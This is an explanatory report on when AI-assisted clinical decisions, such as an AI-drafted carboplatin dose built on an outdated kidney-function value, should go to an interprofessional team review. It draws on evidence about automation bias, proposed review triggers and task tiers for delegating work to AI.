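# When AI-assisted clinical decisions should go to a team: review triggers, records and the physician's final authority

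## What is a team safety review of an AI-assisted clinical decision?

A team safety review, called interprofessional safety review in the clinical literature, is a short, focused review of one clinical decision by members of at least two professions. The team is typically the physician who has to decide, plus a pharmacist, a nurse or a medical specialist. A decision is AI-assisted when an AI system supplied a prediction, a draft or a recommendation and a human remains responsible for the result. A hospital can hardly convene colleagues over every AI output, so it sets a review trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance. When a case meets the condition, someone besides the physician must look at it before the decision takes effect. If the patient cannot wait, the physician acts first and the team holds a retrospective review.

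Hospitals already check dangerous orders several times over, with or without AI, and a team safety review would come on top of that routine.

### How an order reaches the patient

PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a patient-safety primer funded by a US federal health agency, divides the path of a drug into four steps. The clinician orders the drug, choosing its dose, frequency and duration. In a paper-based system, someone then has to read the handwriting correctly and transcribe the order. The pharmacist checks for allergies and drug interactions and dispenses the right quantity. In a hospital, a nurse usually administers the drug. A mistake at any step counts as a medication error even if it never reaches the patient. In PSNet's example, a physician who orders the wrong dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has made an error even if the pharmacist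 notices in time.

Heparin, insulin and chemotherapy are high-alert medications, which are especially likely to cause serious harm if someone uses them in error. Chemotherapy has a longer chain of checks than the other two. *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), published jointly by the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Oncology Nursing Society, allows only practitioners whom the healthcare organisation has found qualified to sign chemotherapy orders, and allows spoken orders only to hold or stop treatment. The record must show how the prescriber calculated the dose and from which variables, how often staff re-evaluate those variables, and what change in them requires a new calculation.

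Staff then make four checks. Before anyone prepares the drug, approved staff check the patient's identity, the drug, the dose, the route, and the calculation and the numbers used in it. During preparation, a second clinician checks the vials, the concentration and the volume. Once the drug is ready, at least two clinicians independently verify it. Two clinicians then do a last check with the patient present, including the infusion pump settings.

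*Clinical, economic and organizational impact of pharmacist interventions on injectable antineoplastic prescriptions* describes a working version of the pharmacy step at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital in France, where the pharmacy makes about 40,000 injectable chemotherapy preparations a year. Physicians there prescribe from standard protocols that they and the pharmacists have validated together. Once a physician signs electronically, the order goes automatically to a pharmacist, who checks a new prescription against the diagnosis, guidelines, the patient's characteristics and the treatment the hospital's cancer board chose.

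Of ASCO's four verifications, only the one before preparation expressly covers the calculation and its inputs. Most of the later checks compare one thing with another, such as the bag with the order or the patient with the label. If the check before preparation misses a wrong number, everyone after it can do their job properly and still deliver the wrong dose.

"Independently", in the strict sense, means that the person checking has not yet seen the conclusion of the AI or of the previous checker. Two people who each work out a figure are a stronger safeguard than two who read it off the same screen.

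### Where AI enters the chain

AI can contribute to a clinical decision at several points. A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, often before anyone has written an order. An alert interrupts the physician, nurse or pharmacist with a warning, such as one about two drugs that interact. More recently, large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) have begun to draft clinical notes, summaries of past laboratory results, lists of possible diagnoses and treatment plans.

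A draft affects a physician's initial judgment more than an alert does. An alert usually flags a possible problem with a decision she has already made, whereas a draft puts an answer on the screen before she starts to think. She can accept, change or reject the draft; a decision not to follow an AI recommendation or alert is an override. Her main hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, because a machine produced it. Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026) add in *The AI Colleague* that generated drafts enter a team's communication in the same register as human speech, whereas older devices produced a beep or a flag.

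In a survey by the American Medical Association (2026), 81 percent of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023, but the most common uses were summarising research and writing documentation. *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey by the research firm KLAS in which 79 percent of organisations used tools that turn speech into clinical notes, while decision support mostly remained in pilots. An AI that drafts a chemotherapy dose was therefore still uncommon in hospitals, at least in 2025. This is a reason to settle the rules early, but it also means that few hospitals have any experience to draw on.

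### The proposal

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (June 2026), Pan, Liu and Liu, of West China Hospital in Chengdu and Vanderbilt University, propose rules for physicians who work with generative AI. They start from the problem that fluent but unreliable output forces physicians to verify sources and context, which takes attention away from their own clinical reasoning. Their framework has three parts: limiting the checking work, settling who has authority over which task, and making the institution answerable for safety alongside the individual. Team review belongs to the third part.

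A team safety review is a focused review that the physician convenes with relevant colleagues, including pharmacists, nurses and specialists, in high-risk scenarios the hospital has specified beforehand, such as chemotherapy dose adjustment. The hospital bases its triggers for review on matters such as the severity and reversibility of possible harm. In urgent cases, the review may be shortened to a rapid confirmation in which each person answers for a stated role. If even that would take too long, the team reviews the case afterwards and documents it. The software should record what each profession contributed and the physician's attestation, a signed statement of what she checked, what she decided and why. Both go into the audit log, the time-stamped record of what the AI produced, who saw it and what they did.

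The physician keeps final authority throughout the review. Final authority is the power and duty to make the treatment decision after hearing the other team members. It does not oblige a pharmacist or nurse to carry out an order they judge unsafe.

Pan and colleagues also write that the team should judge whether the plan is feasible, safe and compatible with the work of the other professions, rather than repeat the individual physician's verification. This is a sensible way to keep the meeting short, but a team that takes the physician's verification as given will miss any factual errors she missed. They do not specify whether the pharmacist should see the AI's draft before forming a view, or how many people a review needs.

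The paper is a conceptual viewpoint, and its proposal is best read as a hypothesis with a fairly detailed design. Pan and colleagues built the framework from existing literature, without collecting data and without a formal expert consensus. They acknowledge that they have no prospective evidence on workflow, clinician acceptance, patient outcomes or unintended consequences. They also warn that the framework could cause delays, add paperwork and produce so many prompts that clinicians stop noticing them. The paper's oncology example is an illustration and does not describe a system that any hospital has deployed.

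### AI as the object of review and AI as the summons

People often run together two arrangements that both involve an AI and a clinical team.

In the arrangement that Pan and colleagues propose, a rule marks an AI's draft recommendation as risky, and the team then reviews whether the recommendation is right.

In other cases, the AI warns that a patient may be in trouble, and the warning brings people together to look at the patient. The standard example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Yuh and colleagues describe two such systems. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals have used TREWS, and COMPOSER tracks more than 150 variables per patient in the emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. In their account of both systems, a nurse evaluates the alert and contacts the physician, and the two decide together whether to start treatment.

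Most of the trial evidence on AI and clinical teams concerns systems that call a team to a patient. Prospective evaluations of two such sepsis systems, TREWS and COMPOSER, reported lower mortality and faster treatment when the workflow functioned well. These results are weak evidence for team review in general, because a sepsis team can examine the patient and so gather evidence that does not come from the AI. A team reviewing a drafted dose has mainly the record, which may be where the error came from.

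The consequences of failure also differ. A false sepsis alert wastes a nurse's time and may lead to unnecessary treatment, but if the team approves a wrong dose, the patient receives it. The sepsis evaluations measured whether help arrived sooner, so they don't show whether a pharmacist and a nurse would notice that an AI had used the wrong laboratory value.

A hospital can combine automatic warnings with reviews. For example, a warning about falling kidney function could prompt a pharmacist to check a dose that a language model drafted. It is still worth assessing the warning and the review separately, because the review can fail even when the warning works perfectly.

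### The running case: a carboplatin dose

The following case is invented. It fills in, with a drug and numbers, the kind of situation that Pan and colleagues sketch.

An oncologist is preparing a cycle of carboplatin, a platinum-based chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose kidneys are failing. An AI system in the hospital's electronic record drafts the dose. Carboplatin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, so the dose has to follow kidney function, and the usual tool is the Calvert formula, which Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for the drug gives as:

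dose (mg) = target AUC × (GFR + 25)

GFR is the glomerular filtration rate, the millilitres of fluid that the kidneys filter per minute. AUC is the area under the curve of the drug's concentration in the blood over time, which measures the patient's total exposure to the drug. The oncologist picks a target AUC, and the formula gives the dose that should produce it.

The formula follows from how the body clears the drug. Exposure equals the dose divided by the clearance rate, so the dose must equal exposure times clearance. *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity* (Caires, Costalonga and Costa e Silva, 2026) describes a study, published in 1989, in which Calvert's group studied 31 patients over 40 courses of treatment. They found that total clearance was the GFR plus about 25 millilitres per minute, which accounts for the drug that leaves by routes other than the kidneys.

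The oncologist's target AUC is 5, within the range of 4 to 6 that Pfizer describes as most appropriate for previously treated patients receiving carboplatin alone. The AI takes a GFR of 90 from an old laboratory result, but the current value is 45.

- With the old value: 5 × (90 + 25) = 575 mg
- With the current value: 5 × (45 + 25) = 350 mg

The draft dose is 225 mg, or 64 percent, too high. The GFR has halved, but the correct dose has fallen by less than half because the formula adds a constant 25 to the GFR. As a rough check on the correct dose, *Accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimates among patients with cancer* reports a median recommended dose of 320 mg for the same target among patients with a measured GFR of 30 to 44.

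With the true GFR in the formula, the 575 mg dose gives the patient an expected AUC of 575 ÷ 70, or about 8.2. In the study behind Pfizer's range, severe shortage of platelets, which help the blood to clot, affected 16 percent of patients at an AUC of 4 to 5 and 33 percent at 6 to 7. Severe shortage of white blood cells affected 13 and 34 percent. The patient's AUC would be above both ranges and would bring little extra benefit, because in ovarian cancer the effect on the tumour nearly levels off at an AUC of 5 to 7, according to *Clinical questions and good practice statements of clinical practice guidelines*.

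Much smaller errors may also matter. Caires and colleagues describe a study of 292 patients in Boston in which those whose dose was more than 15 percent above a better estimate had about three times the risk of death within 90 days. But the confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 9.65, and frailty may explain part of the difference, because estimates of kidney function tend to be wrong in older patients and those who have lost muscle.

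The case treats 45 as the patient's true GFR, but a real team might not, because most hospitals estimate GFR from a blood test instead of measuring it. Caires and colleagues recommend a direct measurement when the estimate is 45 or lower. They also advise recalculating the dose whenever GFR has changed by 20 percent or more, and this patient's GFR passed that threshold long ago.

The draft looks normal. The drug is right, the target is ordinary, and 575 mg would suit a patient with a GFR of 90. Anyone who recalculates the dose from the numbers on the screen will also get 575 mg, because the AI's arithmetic is correct and only its input is out of date. The oncologist has opened the draft but not yet signed it.

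## Why is one clinician's check of the AI not enough?

A physician who checks an AI's draft alone works from the facts the AI selected, in whatever time her schedule allows. In experiments, physicians, nurses, pharmacists and radiologists all made more mistakes after wrong advice from an AI than after right advice, and in some of these experiments they did worse than people who had no AI. This is fairly good evidence that one clinician's check misses errors, but much weaker evidence that a team would do better, because wrong advice misled members of every profession that would sit on the team.

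### How a careful check misses the error

A clinician works differently when she sees the AI's draft first. An oncologist who calculates a carboplatin dose from scratch has to look up the patient's kidney function. If she starts from a finished draft, she already has a figure for kidney function and a dose that agrees with it, so she looks for errors in that dose instead of working out the right one herself. In the running case, nothing in the draft gives her a reason to open the laboratory results.

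Pan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a patient who is short of breath. A physician asks an AI to summarise the history and suggest explanations. The summary reads well but leaves out a recent change of medication and arranges several unlikely diagnoses into one coherent story. The physician may anchor on that story, starting from it and moving too little away from it. Or she may spend her time ruling out the unlikely diagnoses and never consider the change of medication.

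AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, connects this with older findings in psychology. People find it harder to think of other solutions once they have seen a plausible one, and they examine a claim less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect. They also remember information better if they produced it themselves, so a physician who reads a summary may know the patient less well than one who wrote it.

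Checking also takes time. To verify the carboplatin draft properly, the oncologist would have to trace each input to its source: the latest GFR and its date, the dose and blood counts from the last cycle, and the local protocol. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in a hundred contains a serious error and a full check takes five minutes. She would then spend more than eight hours checking for every error she found. Few clinics have that much time, and the checks would use up much of what the drafts were supposed to save. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to lighten the mental load, so clinicians who want that benefit may review the output less carefully.

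A reliable AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because people monitor a system poorly when it seldom fails, a tendency known as automation complacency. Their attention also declines over long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. For safety, they should defer less to such output, because a busy colleague is also likely to approve it without checking it properly.

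Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A physician can check a false statement against the record, but to notice an omission she must already have an idea of what a complete account would contain, which means doing much of the work the draft was meant to spare her. The error in the carboplatin draft is a mixture of the two. The GFR of 90 was a real result on the day of the test, but the draft leaves out the later one. This argument rests more on logic than on experiment, since the experiments described below mostly tested wrong answers rather than omissions.

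Fluent text may also make one clinician's check less reliable. When a colleague writes a clear note about dosing in kidney failure, it is reasonable to assume that she has checked the patient's kidney function. A language model can write an equally clear note from an outdated test result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

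### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports the experiment closest to the oncologist's situation, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

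Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

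These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If all the harm fell on those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. Also, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician.

However, the trial had no group without AI. It compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may be due to correct advice helping the physicians who received it. The trial therefore cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

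Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) compared assessments made with and without AI in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses viewed vital signs and laboratory results from ten historical patient cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Sometimes they worked without AI. Otherwise they also saw a predicted probability of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

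In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article for a wider readership, the three researchers report that participants performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate. When the predictions were most misleading, participants performed 96 to 120 percent worse. Performance was measured by how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A loss of about 100 percent therefore means that the ratings no longer separated the two, and a larger loss means that participants were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

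Without AI, nurses easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm failed. The participants always had the relevant data on the screen, but follow-up analyses suggest that they did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The annotations helped little when a prediction was bad. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the bar showing the prediction overrode everything else. The main limitation is that nearly all the participants were students, most of them undergraduates, and they judged patients they could not visit.

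One experiment suggests that calling in a more senior specialist reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These figures do not carry over to practice, because a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a product with a 30 percent error rate for long.

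The evidence on pharmacists is less clear than it first appears. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 US pharmacists compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. The AI showed half the pharmacists only whether the pills matched, and showed the other half its level of certainty as well.

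Without AI, the pharmacists caught 81.2 percent of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, they caught 76.7 percent if they saw only its verdict and 83.3 percent if they also saw its uncertainty. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice. But each pharmacist checked only two such bottles, so each group made just 30 of these decisions. The groups got 23 and 25 right, and a difference of two decisions is weak evidence for a safety policy.

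The estimates are more reliable for the opposite error, in which the AI rejected a correct bottle, because each pharmacist saw it 16 times. In those cases, pharmacists who saw only the AI's verdict made the right decision 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent without AI. Correct advice clearly helped, raising detection of wrong bottles to between 91.8 and 96.1 percent.

Pharmacists in this experiment had both pictures side by side, so checking was about as easy as it can be. This may be why wrong approvals did so little visible damage. The GFR the oncologist needs is on a different screen from her draft, so she has to decide to look at it.

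Automation bias affects patients' treatment outside the laboratory, though the evidence is older and concerns simpler machines. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians caught most of the errors but accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

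### Can a better display do the job?

If one person's check fails because of how the software presents the answer, changing the software could take fewer resources than calling a meeting. There is some evidence for this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The trial again used six cases, three with planted errors, and physicians could consult the recommendations as they wished.

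This time all the physicians received the flawed advice. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is useful because it suggests that a second opinion doesn't have to come from a person. The true benefit could still be small, since the interval comes close to zero. The trial also provides little evidence about errors that start in the record. Three more models reading the same outdated GFR would probably approve the carboplatin draft.

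Explanations look less promising. Morey and colleagues found little benefit from annotations, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For a stale laboratory value, the most useful change might be to print the date of the GFR next to the dose and turn it red when a newer result exists. A hospital should do this whether or not it also sets up team reviews, though it helps only with errors that somebody has anticipated.

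### Is human oversight only nominal?

Hospitals and regulators often answer worries about AI with a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before it takes effect. AHRQ observes that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, argue that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has time, competence, authority and access to the relevant information, and that a nominal sign-off "can simply relocate automation bias". An essay in JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, suggests that physicians who oversee AI might even make care worse.

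The criticism is strongest where the hospital gets legal protection from the signature but gives the signer no means of checking the draft. If the oncologist has two minutes per draft and no quick way to see where the GFR came from, her approval makes the dose hardly any safer. It may even do some harm, because the pharmacist and the nurse may check the order less carefully when they see that a physician has reviewed it.

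In these experiments, a human check still caught many of the AI's errors. Pharmacists stopped about four in five of the bottles that the AI had wrongly approved. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still rated almost half the mammograms correctly. Across all the bottles, pharmacists made the correct decision 93.1 to 94.2 percent of the time with AI and 91.3 percent without it, even though Lester and colleagues had deliberately lowered the AI's accuracy from 98 to 79 percent.

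Most of the AI's outputs are right and most of its advice helps, so a hospital that looks only at overall accuracy will see an improvement and miss the harm, which is concentrated in the few cases where the AI is wrong. With high-alert medications, even a few errors can cause serious harm. This supports stronger checks on some decisions, but hardly on all of them.

### Would colleagues do better?

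The experiments don't show that a team will catch an error that one person misses. They tested people individually, and none of them compared a lone checker with a group. They also covered every profession that a team safety review would bring in. Physicians followed wrong diagnoses, nursing students followed wrong predictions, radiologists followed wrong ratings and pharmacists rejected correct bottles. The results therefore cast doubt on checks by the physician's colleagues as well as her own.

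If the oncologist forwards the draft to a pharmacist and a nurse, and all three read the same screen, they see the same outdated GFR and have the same reasons to believe it. The pharmacist and nurse also know that the oncologist found nothing wrong, and each may assume that someone else has looked up the laboratory results. Their checks would therefore hardly be independent of hers.

A team has to add something that the physician's check lacked, and the most valuable addition is probably different information. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses in four hospital units scored their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift and updated the score when something changed. The researchers collected these scores because models built on the electronic record may lack information that nurses have. Over more than 31,000 patient-shifts,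 the nurses' worry predicted which patients would deteriorate within 24 hours.

The study was about deterioration, not wrong doses, but it illustrates the general point well. A nurse who has noticed that the carboplatin patient has passed little urine since yesterday has a reason, independent of the draft, to doubt a GFR of 90.

*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups in which 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul discussed scenarios. The nurses described it as normal practice to check an AI's recommendation against the monitor and then reassess the patient, because the monitor's numbers could also be wrong. One said they questioned doctors' orders too, so they could hardly follow an AI without questions.

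It is encouraging that the Istanbul nurses see this as their job. But about 82 percent of them rarely used AI for problems on the unit, and they were reporting what they do or would do. The participants in the study by Morey and colleagues might well have given similar answers before the experiment. The nurses do have the advantage of being able to examine the patient.

A colleague can also do a different task from the first clinician. A pharmacist who is asked "Is this order all right?" may repeat the oncologist's check and stop at the same point. A pharmacist who is asked to "find the latest GFR and calculate the dose from it" starts with the laboratory results. This narrower task takes less judgment but is far more likely to expose this error. However, someone has to know which input needs a separate look, and a pharmacist with a narrow task may miss a mistake outside it, such as a wrong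 diagnosis.

The third possibility is a fresh look, in which the colleague forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. Results are mixed for this approach, which is meant to prevent anchoring. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. Yin and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own first judgment, but in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who gave their own judgment first rarely changed it afterwards.

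Kim and colleagues' experiment with 50 pharmacists measured trust in the AI rather than the accuracy of decisions, so it does not settle the question. When the AI interrupted a pharmacist to challenge a bottle that was correct, trust in it fell further than when its advice had been visible all along.

The two earlier results may be easier to reconcile in a team than in one person. The veterinary radiologists had to correct themselves, which people dislike doing. If the pharmacist calculates a dose of 350 mg without seeing the draft, and the screen shows 575 mg, he and the oncologist can find the conflict by comparing the two numbers, without either having doubted their own work. This is a reason to expect a fresh look to work better when a second person takes it, though none of these experiments tested that.

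Han and colleagues' conditions for meaningful oversight apply to the colleague as much as to the physician. A pharmacist with thirty orders waiting will recalculate from the draft because it is quicker. A nurse who knows about the urine output but has no recognised way to hold up the order may keep her doubt to herself. A specialist who joins by telephone and hears only the oncologist's summary gets only the facts that the AI selected and the oncologist passed on.

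How the oncologist words her next message could therefore matter more than how many people receive it. If she writes to the pharmacist, "AI suggests 575 mg, looks right to me, do you agree?", he will probably run the formula on the draft's figures and agree. He would have to look up the GFR himself if she sent only the patient's name, the drug and the target AUC, and asked what dose he would give.

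## Which AI-assisted decisions should trigger a team review?

A team should review an AI-assisted decision when an error could cause serious harm that is hard to undo and something about the patient, the data or the tool makes an error more likely. The trigger should depend on facts that staff or software can check even when the draft looks fine. In the running case, the oncologist suspects nothing, so a rule that relied on her suspicion would not protect her patient.

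### Why not review everything?

The simplest policy is to review every case that involved AI. In April 2026 Matthew Gold, a physician, proposed a similar policy to the section of the American Medical Association (AMA) that represents hospital medical staffs. His resolution, *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (AMA, 2026), recommends regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly or monthly, about all patients whose care has involved AI recommendations since the last meeting. The physicians would discuss how those patients fared, what treatment their doctors now propose, and any delayed consequences of earlier care.

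Discussing all patients at a meeting has an advantage over using triggers, which catch only the kinds of case that somebody thought of in advance. A meeting might reveal, for example, that a tool keeps picking up old laboratory values, even if nobody had thought to look for that.

But the meetings would often come too late. If the oncologist signs the carboplatin order today, a monthly meeting would discuss the dose after the patient had received it. The list would also grow with every new tool. If 300 patients a week qualified, spending two minutes on each would take ten hours a week, and two minutes is hardly enough to find an outdated GFR. These meetings are better suited to learning from past cases than to preventing dosing errors.

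According to the AMA's *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026), the committee that heard testimony on the resolution found strong support for the idea but recommended removing the meetings. It was reluctant to make medical staffs attend another meeting, noted that many facilities had already begun to set up AI committees, and preferred to let each facility work out the procedure. Its replacement text recommends physician reviews of "all augmented intelligence recommendations that impact patient care" (augmented intelligence is the AMA's term for AI).

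The amendment removed the meetings but kept the word "all". Read literally, it is stricter than the original in one respect, because a physician would have to review each recommendation and not just each patient's outcome. But many hospitals could say that their physicians already do this when they sign an order. Those hospitals would still rely on one clinician's check, which team review is supposed to strengthen.

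The section sent the resolution to the AMA's policy-making House of Delegates in June (AMA, *2026 OMSS Annual Meeting highlights*, 2026). It became Resolution 248, and the *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (AMA, 2026) lists it among the items the committee recommended for adoption as amended. A committee's recommendation does not make AMA policy. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), the AMA's news account of the AI policies that delegates adopted, does not mention the resolution. Delegates did adopt a policy supporting best practices for AI in physician-led teams, but as Henry reports it, the policy does not specify which decisions a team should review.

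Gold's resolution also quotes an older AMA policy, under which oversight should be proportionate to the harm an AI system might cause. Triggers fit this policy much better than a review of all patients does, provided that a hospital can say what makes one decision riskier than another.

### Four dimensions of risk

Pan and colleagues propose that hospitals classify triggers on four dimensions.

Severity is how much a wrong recommendation would harm the patient. It does not depend on how often the AI is wrong, so it is high for a carboplatin dose even when the tool has a good track record.

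The second dimension combines irreversibility with time pressure. Once carboplatin is in the patient's blood, staff can treat the consequences but can hardly remove the drug. The two factors can conflict, because irreversible harm is a reason to wait for colleagues and time pressure is a reason not to. Pan and colleagues count both as grounds for more review and let urgency change the form it takes. A hospital would do well to rate the two separately. In the running case, the oncologist can safely take an hour to check the dose, so irreversibility should determine whether the decision goes to a team.

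Uncertainty or conflict covers cases where the model's output is uncertain, where it is unclear where a figure or claim came from (such as a GFR without a date), or where the clinician disagrees with the AI's output.

The last dimension, which Pan and colleagues call equity sensitivity, covers decisions where algorithmic bias could distort the recommendation for some groups of patients. A physician can rarely detect such bias because she sees one patient at a time and the pattern appears only across many. The hospital therefore has to identify the sensitive situations beforehand. It can use its own validation results, known gaps in the tool's performance, and a list of high-stakes decisions, such as triage or the intensity of treatment. The software then triggers a review automatically in those situations, and clinicians can also request one themselves. Pan and colleagues add that hospitals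 should use demographic data here to look for bias and not to justify treating groups differently.

The running case has a mild version of this problem, because a dosing tool that relies on estimated GFR may work less well for older patients and those who have lost muscle.

It is less clear how a hospital should combine the four dimensions. Pan and colleagues reserve second review for cases that involve high severity, irreversibility, time pressure, substantial uncertainty, conflict with the clinician's judgment or an equity-sensitive context. If any one is enough, time pressure alone would qualify a large share of emergency department decisions. Requiring all of them would exclude nearly every case, including the carboplatin draft, which is not urgent.

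One workable compromise is to send a case to the team only if an error could do serious harm and at least one of the other dimensions also gives reason for review. This goes beyond what Pan and colleagues propose, but it would keep the number of reviews down.

A trigger also doesn't have to lead to a full team review. In their scheme, a reversible task with little uncertainty calls for a brief check by the physician. A riskier task requires the physician to reason independently of the AI and sign an attestation. The next levels are second review and team review.

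### Four tiers of task

The four dimensions describe a particular decision, but Pan and colleagues also sort tasks in advance by what the AI may do, in a scheme they call the automation scope of practice. A hospital splits its workflow into tasks and gives each one a starting tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. It then uses the four dimensions to check whether the task needs more review, and decides who may act on the output and who must supervise.

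- Tier 0 covers tasks that the hospital may not delegate to AI, such as a final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing or withholding urgent care. The AI may supply information or options. The physician makes the judgment and signs an attestation, and high-stakes or contested cases get a second review.
- Tier 1 covers assistive work, such as drafting a note or summarising earlier test results. The output is easy to verify and does not lead directly to an action. A clinician checks it for errors and omissions.
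- Tier 2 covers supervised analysis, such as a preliminary list of diagnoses or a warning that a dose may be too high for a patient's kidneys. The physician must explicitly accept, change or reject the output before anyone acts on it.
- Tier 3 covers routine steps that the AI may carry out within fixed rules, such as scheduling follow-up visits or helping to prioritise referrals of stable outpatients. The hospital monitors the results afterwards, and unusual cases go to a clinician.

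A higher tier number means that the AI may play a larger part in the task, not that the task is more dangerous. A tier 3 reminder is usually safer than a tier 2 warning about a drug interaction, and tier 0 contains the most dangerous tasks. Because the numbers are easy to misread, a hospital that adopts the scheme might do better to use the tier names instead.

A task moves from its starting tier to a stricter one when the patient is unstable, when the input data are incomplete or unreliable, or when the model has not been validated for the situation. The same applies if the recommendation affects a vulnerable or underserved group, or if an error would be hard to reverse. For example, an AI may help prioritise a stable patient's referral to a heart clinic, but a clinician has to take over if the patient develops chest pain.

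Chemotherapy dosing starts in tier 0, the strictest tier, so it cannot be escalated further. Tier 0 always requires the physician's judgment and attestation, but it requires a second review only for high-stakes or contested cases. The tier alone therefore does not determine whether the oncologist's colleagues need to review a particular dose.

In Pan and colleagues' oncology example, an AI drafts a chemotherapy dose, so they presumably accept this as long as the physician decides. A strict reading of tier 0 might still rule out such a draft, since a single finished dose is closer to a recommendation than to a set of options. A cautious hospital could have the software display the target AUC and the latest GFR with its date, and leave the dose field empty.

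### What a written trigger can look like

A trigger is easiest to write when it names a task or a drug. A hospital with a list of high-alert medications could adopt the rule "A team reviews every AI-drafted dose of a drug on the list." Software can apply this rule without judgment, and it works even when nobody has doubts. Its typical failure is sending too many decisions to review. The Grenoble pharmacy makes more than 100 chemotherapy preparations a day on average, and if AI drafted all those doses, no team could discuss each one properly. The list also misses drugs that are dangerous only for certain patients. An ordinary antibiotic that the kidneys clear may be harmless to most people but reach toxic levels in a patient whose kidneys are failing.

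Rules about the patient close part of this gap. A hospital might write: "A team reviews the AI's dose if the patient is unstable, if the tool was not validated in patients like this one, or if a required laboratory value is missing." This rule would not catch the error in the carboplatin draft, because the GFR field contains a value, 90. It would catch the error only if the software also checked how old each value was and whether a newer one existed.

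The validation criterion depends on developers disclosing the population and practice setting for which they intend a tool, as AMA policy asks them to do. Without that information, the hospital cannot tell which patients fall outside the intended population or setting.

Disagreement is another natural reason to call colleagues, and the rule could read, "A team reviews the case if the AI's recommendation conflicts with the physician's judgment, a guideline or the local protocol." This only works if somebody disagrees. If automation bias has already led the physician to accept the AI's draft, the rule won't trigger a review. The oncologist and the AI currently agree on 575 mg, for example, so it wouldn't send that dose to a team.

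This rule can also encourage busy physicians to accept the AI's answer to save time, because only an override leads to a meeting. Hospitals can avoid both problems by comparing the draft with something other than the physician's opinion of it, such as a dose that a pharmacist or a simple calculator works out from the current laboratory results.

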